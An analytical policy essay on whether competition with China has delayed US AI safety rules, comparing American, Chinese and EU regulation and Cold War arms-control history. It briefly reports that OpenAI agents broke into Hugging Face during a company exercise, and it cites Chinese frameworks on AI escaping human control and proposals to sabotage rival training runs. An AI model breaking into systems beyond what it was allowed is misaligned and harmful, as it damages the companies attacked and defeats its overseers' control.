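Nobody can observe how China would respond to an American rule that does not exist, and its response matters more for some rules than for others. The United States gives up very little by requiring companies to publish their safety plans, even if China does nothing in return. But if American companies have to stop training for six months, China's response could determine whether the United States keeps its lead.

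### How big is the lead?

Trump said China was "one year behind us", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), but did not explain what he was measuring. He might have meant how long Chinese developers take to match the best American model on tests, rather than how long China would need to match American computing power or use AI militarily.

Abiri relies mostly on test scores from Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index*. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. During 2024 the gap also fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

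The figures describe models nearly two years old, and they probably exaggerated the convergence even then. As two models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is pulling ahead on harder work that the test leaves out. People who vote on answers to everyday questions may also not notice which model is better at difficult research.

Abiri notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and that private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 against $9.3 billion in China. He thinks Chinese developers still kept up because methods were becoming cheaper, companies were publishing many of their models, and researchers were moving between employers and countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly spent about $6 million on the training behind a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, although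 its total development costs were probably much higher.

If a rule slowed American progress by 10 per cent while China kept moving at the old American pace, the United States would lose about 1.2 months of its lead each year. A twelve-month lead would last ten years, and a three-month lead two and a half. Trump's own estimate of a one-year lead therefore weakens his case, since a country that far ahead can be more cautious than one that is barely in front.

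The four claims are also hard to reconcile, because the third is true only if the lead is fragile enough for a modest rule to threaten it, and the fourth only if the lead lasts long enough to be worth taking risks for. Both can be true if the next year or two of AI development is unusually decisive, but that prediction needs its own evidence.

### The missile gap

American governments have misjudged a rival's progress before, overestimating Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket built to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and American politicians began to talk about a "missile gap". John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he did not want to reveal what they showed. In September 1961 American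 intelligence used satellite photographs to cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, though there were only four.

Some restraint was possible despite the imagined missile gap. The suspension of nuclear tests began in late 1958, when American fears were near their height. It would have been harder to win support for limits on the missiles themselves. A missile freeze at the end of 1960 would have preserved an American lead, but anyone who believed in the gap would have thought it preserved a Soviet one.

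Americans in 1960 thought they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles when they were ahead. Trump says the United States is ahead in AI and fears losing the lead, so any error he is making would be in the opposite direction. But in both periods, some of the loudest warnings came from people who stood to benefit. The Air Force, which produced the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, wanted more missiles of its own, and AI companies that warn about China want fewer rules.

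Outsiders can check Chinese AI more easily than they could check Soviet missiles, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and anyone can test them. But outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so an estimate of the lead could still be badly wrong in either direction. Correcting the estimate might not change policy much, just as learning the truth about Soviet missiles did not stop the American build-up. Congress would not automatically revive a safety rule it had shelved because of a mistaken estimate.

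### Is the lead worth the risk?

*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that when CBS interviewer Ross Douthat asked Trump whether the race with China justified the dangers of AI, Trump replied that the dangers were manageable. He also told Douthat that "the risk is not nearly as real as they talk". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that in September he had dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as "a hoax" and suggested that China might be among those benefiting from them.

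So Trump mostly denies that there is a large danger to weigh against the lead, which makes China less important to his position than it sounds. With the invented numbers used earlier (a harm of 100, a domestic cost of 5 and a 70 per cent chance of lock-in), a government that puts the chance of harm below about 7 per cent should wait even if it has no rival. If Trump's estimate is that low, China gives him an additional reason to wait, but he would not regulate even without a rival.

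Abiri accepts that the danger is serious and argues that going without rules makes a country less secure. He calls the belief that deregulation brings security the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions: that moving faster produces a durable lead, that rules cause significant delay, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than unregulated development takes away. He rejects all three. If rivals catch up within months, he argues, a country that abandons safety rules accepts permanent risks in return for a temporary advantage. The risks begin with cyberattacks and automated propaganda, followed by help for people making biological weapons and eventually by systems that nobody can control. Each government's decision to deregulate also gives the other a reason to do the same.

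One good reply is that a temporary lead could be enough. Abiri admits that the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. He cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that the first country to lead in AI would gain advantages that build on each other. For example, a small lead might grow if AI systems came to do much of the work of designing their successors. Test scores from 2024 cannot rule this out, because AI systems did much less of that work then.

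Rapid catching-up by Chinese companies is also a problem for Abiri's side. If they publish models with the same dangerous abilities a few months later, an American law against misuse protects people only for those months. This objection is weaker against rules on what happens inside American companies. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an American company's own exercise, which American law could have governed whatever China did.

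Some safety rules would also help protect the lead. A draft House bill in June 2026 would have required large developers to explain how they guard their unreleased models against theft. If such a rule stops a Chinese spy from copying a model, its rival loss is negative, and someone who cares only about beating China should want it early. The argument for waiting doesn't apply to these cases because it treats regulation as a single quantity.

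### American rules since 2024

The table lists the main decisions on general AI safety in date order. They are all domestic. Several concern federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws.

| Date | Decision | Place of China in the argument | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Absent from the veto message | Industry opposition; objections to judging models by size |
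| 20 January 2025 | Trump cancels President Biden's order on AI | Prominent | Republican opposition to the order's aims |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws, 99–1 | Prominent among the moratorium's supporters | Federalism; child protection |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Minor | Narrower bill; support from Anthropic |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 attacks state AI laws | A race with unnamed adversaries | Industry complaints about a patchwork of laws |
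| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Minor | No federal law on frontier safety |
| 12 February 2026 | White House opposes Utah's HB 286 | Absent from the published quotation | General opposition to state AI laws |
| May 2026 | Illinois legislature passes SB 315 | Absent from its stated aims | Demand for transparency about large models |
| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | American leadership, with no rival named | Catastrophic risk; the patchwork |
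| 19 November 2026 | A sponsor rewrites its preemption clause | Not the issue | Election result; support for state laws |

A more threatening China evidently did not stop California from regulating AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut their models down. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size instead of how people used them. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The race with China looked closer by then because the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American investors. The comparison is loose, though, because SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047.

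At the federal level, politicians have sometimes used China to justify decisions they had already made. On 27 January 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that DeepSeek's success showed that Trump was right to cancel Biden's AI order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. But Trump had cancelled the order on his first day in office, and six months earlier the Republican platform had promised to do so on the grounds that it obstructed innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

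The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is the best test of how much the China argument could influence Congress. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on such laws as part of a budget bill, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, wanted states to be able to protect children and artists until Congress did. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, who had supported the ban, voted to remove it. Still, nearly all the senators wanted to beat China, and they did not think this required them to block state AI laws.

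Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week later. Colorado was more cautious and replaced its 2024 AI law after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over it, but before any court had ruled. According to a privacy group, the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

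Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill went no further. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so the administration's opposition does not seem to have harmed him with Republican voters.

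### Industry, federalism and ideology

Companies can argue for one national AI rule instead of fifty without mentioning China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. When the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, CCIA's president praised the proposal's urgency about American leadership and warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite lawsuits.

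The companies have also changed their position on the race. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In September 2026 he led calls to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk supported him. The companies were competing with China both times. Feng points to other influences on Trump, including Sacks, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and the roughly $1 trillion that companies were about to invest in data centres in one year.

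States' rights divide both parties. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have required safety plans from large developers, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Reports differed on what would happen to existing laws such as SB 53 and one Illinois had just passed. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override them, but a document from Trahan's office said they would be "federalized", and the draft's text did not distinguish that from preemption. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the suspension.

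The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises that it will keep the United States "the global leader in AI". In this case, the wish to lead was a reason to pass a law. Trahan had said the earlier draft would let the United States set the world's standard, and Senator Chuck Schumer had argued in 2023 that China might otherwise "set the rules of the game". Rivals can push each other to write rules sooner if each thinks other countries will copy whoever writes them first. But Schumer's effort produced no general law on AI safety.

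After the midterm elections, the balance shifted towards the states. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

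Judging by this record, China has had less effect on the timing of domestic rules than the speeches suggest. Officials did cite China at the time, which is one sign that a rival has caused a delay. But state legislatures kept passing laws while the rivalry continued, and the White House became more open to rules in November 2026 after losing an election. Trump had also met Xi in September, so domestic politics was not the only thing that had changed. The argument about China seems to have had the most influence inside the executive branch, where it gave Trump a national-security reason for a policy that his party and much of the industry already wanted. It may also have discouraged legislators from proposing stricter bills, an effect that would not appear in a list of bills.

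### Rules aimed at China

Fear of China has had a much clearer effect on rules that restrict China itself. In October 2022, seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT and a year before Biden's order on AI safety, the United States barred the sale of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Officials said they wanted as large a lead as possible in the technologies that depend on such chips, so the rule was made in anticipation of the most powerful models. More than four years later, Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

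Export controls moved faster partly because the Commerce Department already had the power to impose them without a vote in Congress, much as the NIH could attach conditions to its research grants. The politics were also easier because much of the burden of chip controls falls on China, although American companies lose money too. Nvidia said in May 2025 that new restrictions would cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

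That cost helps explain why the controls have not steadily tightened. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Feng sees a contradiction in trying to beat China while letting it buy the hardware to compete. Supporters of the sales answer that Chinese developers who depend on American chips have less reason to build their own. Either way, an administration that put America's lead first would have found the sales hard to approve.

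In November 2026, Congress moved towards tighter controls on chips after reports that American officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist a week after its 16 November rule on chips rented abroad. Members of both parties tried to add further controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported new restrictions. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought Congress might act on chips before the end of the session, while the scope and timing of any rules for American developers remained uncertain.

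## Have China and the European Union regulated AI earlier?

China and the European Union (EU) both trail the United States in AI, and both adopted binding rules on it while Congress was still holding hearings. These dates suggest that competition with a stronger country does not always delay regulation, but they are weak evidence without considering what the rules cover. A rule on what a chatbot may tell the public sets a country back much less in a technology race than a rule on what its laboratories may build.

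### Chinese rules on content and services

On 25 November 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and two other agencies issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, voices and video. Providers had to label such content as synthetic. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, uses this timing to show how quickly an AI rule can go out of date.

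China's deep-synthesis rules were reactive, although their timing makes them look anticipatory. Face-swapped videos had circulated since 2017, and a Chinese face-swapping app called Zao became a craze in 2019. The regulators were early only with text generators, which had not yet come into mass use.

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, approved the final measures in May and put them into force on 15 August. Services that could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment, and their output had to respect "core socialist values". These measures were reactive too, because ChatGPT had already demonstrated the capability, but they came before most Chinese companies had deployed generative AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the measures,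 then released several major products once the measures took effect.

China's rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours. The rules came more than a decade after Microsoft launched a companion chatbot, Xiaoice, in China in 2014.

China was under competitive pressure when it wrote the 2023 measures. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. After ChatGPT's release they felt weak and favoured flexible rules that would help Chinese companies catch up. The measures fit this account. The April draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version required them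 only to take effective steps to improve it. The final version also exempted systems that companies developed but did not offer to the public in China. American competition seems to have softened the measures without delaying them much, since they took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

The CAC could move quickly because it can issue rules without a vote, as the US Commerce Department can with export controls. The Communist Party also didn't need to wait for evidence that uncensored text might threaten it. In the act-or-wait model, a government that is certain of the harm (p = 1) should act whenever C + L is less than H, whatever the chance of lock-in. The rival loss, L, was small because a company could train its next model while the CAC checked the last one's answers.

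Enforcement has been slower. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the regulator penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking labelling rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes stricter enforcement, driven by labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules. The duty to label dates from 2022, though the CAC added more detailed requirements in 2025.

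### Chinese measures on dangerous capabilities

Chinese officials have also written about AI escaping human control. A safety framework of September 2024, which a standards body drafted under the CAC's guidance, did not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. CNA reports that the 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, the edition of 14 September 2026 noted a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. The framework described these dangers early, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

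In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents that listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour. The policy came two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but well after companies had put agents into service. China has also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the consultancy Concordia AI, told CNA it would be the first in the world.

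A broader law may follow. On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, said it was speeding up legislation to cover AI from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report, reports that he wanted developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes.

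Chinese officials may have considered limits on releasing the most advanced models. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write in a commentary carried by the Slovenian newspaper Delo that the government sent CAC and NDRC representatives to Chinese laboratories to discuss this, but they do not say how they know. There is better evidence that officials discussed a narrower measure, limiting foreigners' access to the models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that the commerce ministry led and the NDRC attended. If Lee and Hedlin mean the same meetings, the limits under discussion would not have kept a dangerous model from Chinese users.

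China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the list was final, which no earlier revision had required. The draft would restrict exports of the core technology of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on sensitive data. It would also cover models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Companies could still build such models and release them in China under the export controls. As in the United States, officials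 moved faster on controls directed abroad than on safety limits for their own developers.

### Beijing's position on slowing down

When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, called the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve their country's dominance. Amodei had given the paper some grounds for suspicion by also urging tighter curbs on Chinese developers to maintain the American lead, and a country that is behind has good reason to refuse a slowdown on those terms.

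Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI's risks seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's view of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese developers showed little interest in slowing down on their own. They released 16 models in one month, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, and a DeepSeek engineer said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

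### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few practices and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Companies were already selling such software, so this part of the law was reactive.

The 2021 draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Member governments began discussing provisions for them later that year, and the release of ChatGPT made the question urgent. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these models instead of binding duties, partly out of concern for European developers. The final Act of June 2024 nonetheless contained binding duties.

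Those duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies partly by a compute threshold, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The EU adopted the duties before any AI system was known to have broken into a company by itself, much as the United States issued its gene-splicing guidelines when gene splicing had caused no epidemic, but enforcement came late.

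### Why did the EU postpone the high-risk duties?

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed duties for most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), presents the amendments as part of a programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce the burden of regulation. The Commission attributed the change of dates to member states' delays in appointing authorities and the bodies that check products, and to the lack of technical standards for high-risk systems. Standards turn a broad requirement, such as human oversight, into something a company can test. The Commission warned that applying the rules without them would raise costs and slow innovation. It estimated that the whole package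 would save between €297 million and €433 million, but published no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

A lack of standards explains the delay better than concern about competitiveness does. The Commission first proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. It had little reason to add that condition if it only wanted the duties to start later. The final law set fixed dates instead, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Companies can plan around those dates, but they won't have to comply sooner if the standards are ready early.

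The legislators were also short of time. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, they wanted to adopt the amendments before the existing duties began on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July.

Concern about competitiveness probably influenced how the EU responded to the missing standards. The Act allowed the Commission to write temporary specifications, and authorities could have let the duties begin and enforced them leniently. The Commission also proposed less paperwork for mid-sized companies, a change that had little to do with the missing standards. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes the wider digital package as an attempt to make the EU more competitive in technology.

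But the Commission's statement of reasons does not mention China or the United States, and the EU can want successful companies without treating either country as a rival. The EU also did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which it might have done if it feared losing a race to build them. This is weak evidence against rivalry, because those duties fall mainly on American developers and a delay would have done little for European ones. The EU even tightened the Act by adding two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. One covers apps that make fake nude images of people.

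### How early were the rules?

The table compares the main Chinese and European rules with the capabilities they cover.

| Rule | Capability at adoption | Adopted | Binding | Early or late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: deep synthesis | Face-swapping apps in wide use; text generators little known | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | After deployment, before mass use of chatbots |
| China: generative AI | ChatGPT in mass use abroad; few Chinese services | May 2023 | 15 August 2023 | After demonstration, before most Chinese deployment |
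| China: human-like services | Companion chatbots in service for years | 2026 | 15 July 2026 | After deployment |
| China: law on AI from development to use | Agents in service; serious incidents known | Not yet | Not yet | After deployment and the first incidents |
| EU: high-risk uses | In service before 2021 | June 2024 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | After deployment |
| EU: general-purpose models | In mass use; no known attacks by autonomous agents | June 2024 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | After deployment, before the feared attacks |

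China regulated public chatbots before the EU did, but the EU was quicker to impose binding duties on the risks of the most powerful models. Competitive pressure did not stop either from legislating before the United States, but it may have weakened the rules they adopted, as it seems to have done in China in 2023.

### Did the early rules age badly?

Neuillé argues that ChatGPT made the 2022 deep-synthesis rules inadequate almost immediately. The chatbot raised concerns the rules did not address, such as the effect on jobs, and the term "deep synthesis" never caught on with the public. But the rules already listed question-and-answer dialogue as a covered technology. The CAC also kept them when it added the 2023 measures, which told providers to label generated images and video as the 2022 rules required.

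The AI Act also had trouble keeping up with the technology. According to Leicht's *A Moving Target*, its drafters concentrated on finished systems just as general-purpose models became more important. They then added duties that depended partly on the computation used in training, but developers began improving their models by letting them compute for longer while answering. The EU had to make further adjustments in a code of practice. Leicht concludes that governments do not yet know enough for comprehensive regulation. He still supports reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and outside testing, because these are useful whichever technical method succeeds.

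Both governments were able to correct their rules. The EU added general-purpose models to the Act before passing it. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in less than eight months, while the Act took more than three years. The NDRC has promised to review China's planned legislation regularly and change clauses that no longer fit. These cases support Collingridge's view that acting on limited knowledge is less dangerous when a government can revise its decision.

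But a legislature can also use a quick amendment to postpone a duty, and companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare. Companies do not yet have to comply with the EU's high-risk duties, so it is too soon to say how well those duties have aged. China's requirement to label artificial content has lasted better than its critics expected, probably because it does not depend on how a machine produced the content.

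### Does China have guardrails?

China has binding rules for chatbots and other public AI services, so President Trump's claim that it "has no guardrails" is wrong about those services. The claim is closer to the truth about dangerous capabilities. China has published warnings and instructions about loss of control, but no known Chinese rule limits the capabilities of the models a laboratory may train.

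China would also struggle to enforce such a limit now. Lee and Hedlin point out that several agencies share responsibility for AI and some lack technical expertise. Many of the best specialists work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models. Z.ai and Concordia AI are preparing a scheme that would hold back the riskiest models until reviewers had examined them, but a company and a consultancy cannot impose it on the rest of the industry.

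American officials who worry about losing to a rival need to know whether Chinese rules slow Chinese research. The 2023 measures delayed products by months, but Chinese developers were still closing the gap with American ones in the summer of 2026. China's existing rules therefore give the United States little assurance that China would match a limit on frontier models. But they show that a country can impose binding rules on AI companies while trying to catch up with a rival.

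## How well do Cold War comparisons fit AI?

China and the United States can each regulate their own laboratories, but a shared limit on how capable AI may become would need an agreement between them. People who argue about such an agreement often draw comparisons with the Cold War. Allison (2024), a Harvard political scientist, calls nuclear weapons the most recent comparable case. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that nuclear analogies have returned even though several nuclear treaties have collapsed, and that some analysts think these analogies distract from what is new about AI.

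### The 1946 plan

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) treat the American plan of 1946 for international control of the atomic bomb as a warning. They argue that calls to pause AI development, to abolish it or to create a global governing body repeat nuclear proposals that failed, because each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. They add that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor would use to threaten its survival. That is true of the bomb but too strong as a general rule, since in the 1972 agreements, which Kissinger helped negotiate, both superpowers gave up the right to develop missile defences in space.

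Kissinger and Allison still urged governments to restrain AI before building it into their security systems, and they asked President Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss it within weeks. Only the United States and China could then train the most sophisticated models, and Kissinger and Allison expected the opportunity for a two-country agreement to be brief.

The historian Niall Ferguson also wants talks now, but for a different reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. China had nothing similar, so Ferguson thinks China has reason to fear an American cyberattack and should negotiate while it is behind.

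The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it responded by building a bomb as fast as it could. Ferguson answers that China has more to fear than the Soviet Union did, because President Truman showed more restraint than American leaders do today. But fear need not lead China to negotiate. Ferguson himself thinks China might instead take control of the waters around Taiwan, the island where a single company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

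The 1946 plan failed largely because one side had the weapon, the other expected to have it soon, and neither would make its main concession first. AI only partly fits this pattern. The United States is ahead, but its rival also has advanced models, so both could stop at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union could have done with the hydrogen bomb in 1952. The lead is also shorter. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, whereas the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. A country that expects to catch up so quickly has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind.

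### The 1972 agreements

*Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, an article in The National Interest, cites the Moscow summit of 1972 as grounds for optimism because it produced two arms agreements while the superpowers went on competing. The summit is a less useful guide to when to negotiate. The Soviet Union had waited until it was close to parity with the United States, and writers on AI draw opposite conclusions from that delay.

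Ferguson sees the Soviet delay as a mistake to avoid. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, thinks the United States should widen its lead before it seeks a deal. Writing before the presidents' meeting in May 2026, he estimated that China was eight months behind and that stricter chip controls could stretch the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thought China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own models in return for modest limits on American ones, and would fear reprisals enough to keep its word.

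The Cold War record supports McGuire's prediction that China will resist limits while it believes it can catch up, but gives less support to his remedy. When the Soviet Union was far behind, it chose to build weapons instead of negotiating, and the American lead in multiple-warhead missiles made the United States less willing to negotiate too. The most literal lesson of 1972 would be to let China reach parity and then negotiate. McGuire considers and rejects this because the United States would have to trust China not to misuse its new power.

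Parity may not have the same result with AI as it did with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of the 1946 plan is extracted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If there isn't one, two equal rivals could each still hope to pull ahead, and a government that waits for both sides to feel they have enough might wait indefinitely.

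*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China already deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, because each could sabotage the other's project. A state might corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the building. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It proposes that states agree not to fortify data centres against attack, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defences kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation.

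Such an agreement would be early, since no state is known to have put a leading AI project underground. It would also share two advantages of the 1972 treaty. Underground data centres, like missile defences, would be expensive, and they would be hard to hide because a rival would probably notice the digging. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the cost of a leading project into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

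The deterrent fits less well. A government would know if nuclear missiles had hit it, but under this scheme it would have to judge whether a rival's unfinished project was dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and agreed warnings to reduce the chance of a mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that sabotage would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently, and that it could lead to war. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

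### The hotline and the Cuban crisis

McGuire uses the Cuban missile crisis to explain why China distrusts arms control. American and Soviet leaders came close to catastrophe together, and Chinese leaders have no such memory. He claims that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive before the crisis, which overlooks the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961. He still does not want to wait for an AI crisis, because that would be a bet on a disaster terrible enough to change Chinese policy.

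Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also expect that a near miss could bring rivals together quickly, but add that the rivals might still refuse to sign an agreement they could not verify. They therefore think governments should develop ways to verify compliance before a crisis makes them want an agreement.

Like the 1963 hotline, the AI incident channel was easy to accept because it weakens neither side. It is much less clear that a communication link leads to limits. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in January 2026 that neither the United States nor China could safely race ahead without talking to the other about the risks. His *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* begins with the 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably a special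 case, because he sees no other military field in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

### Inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

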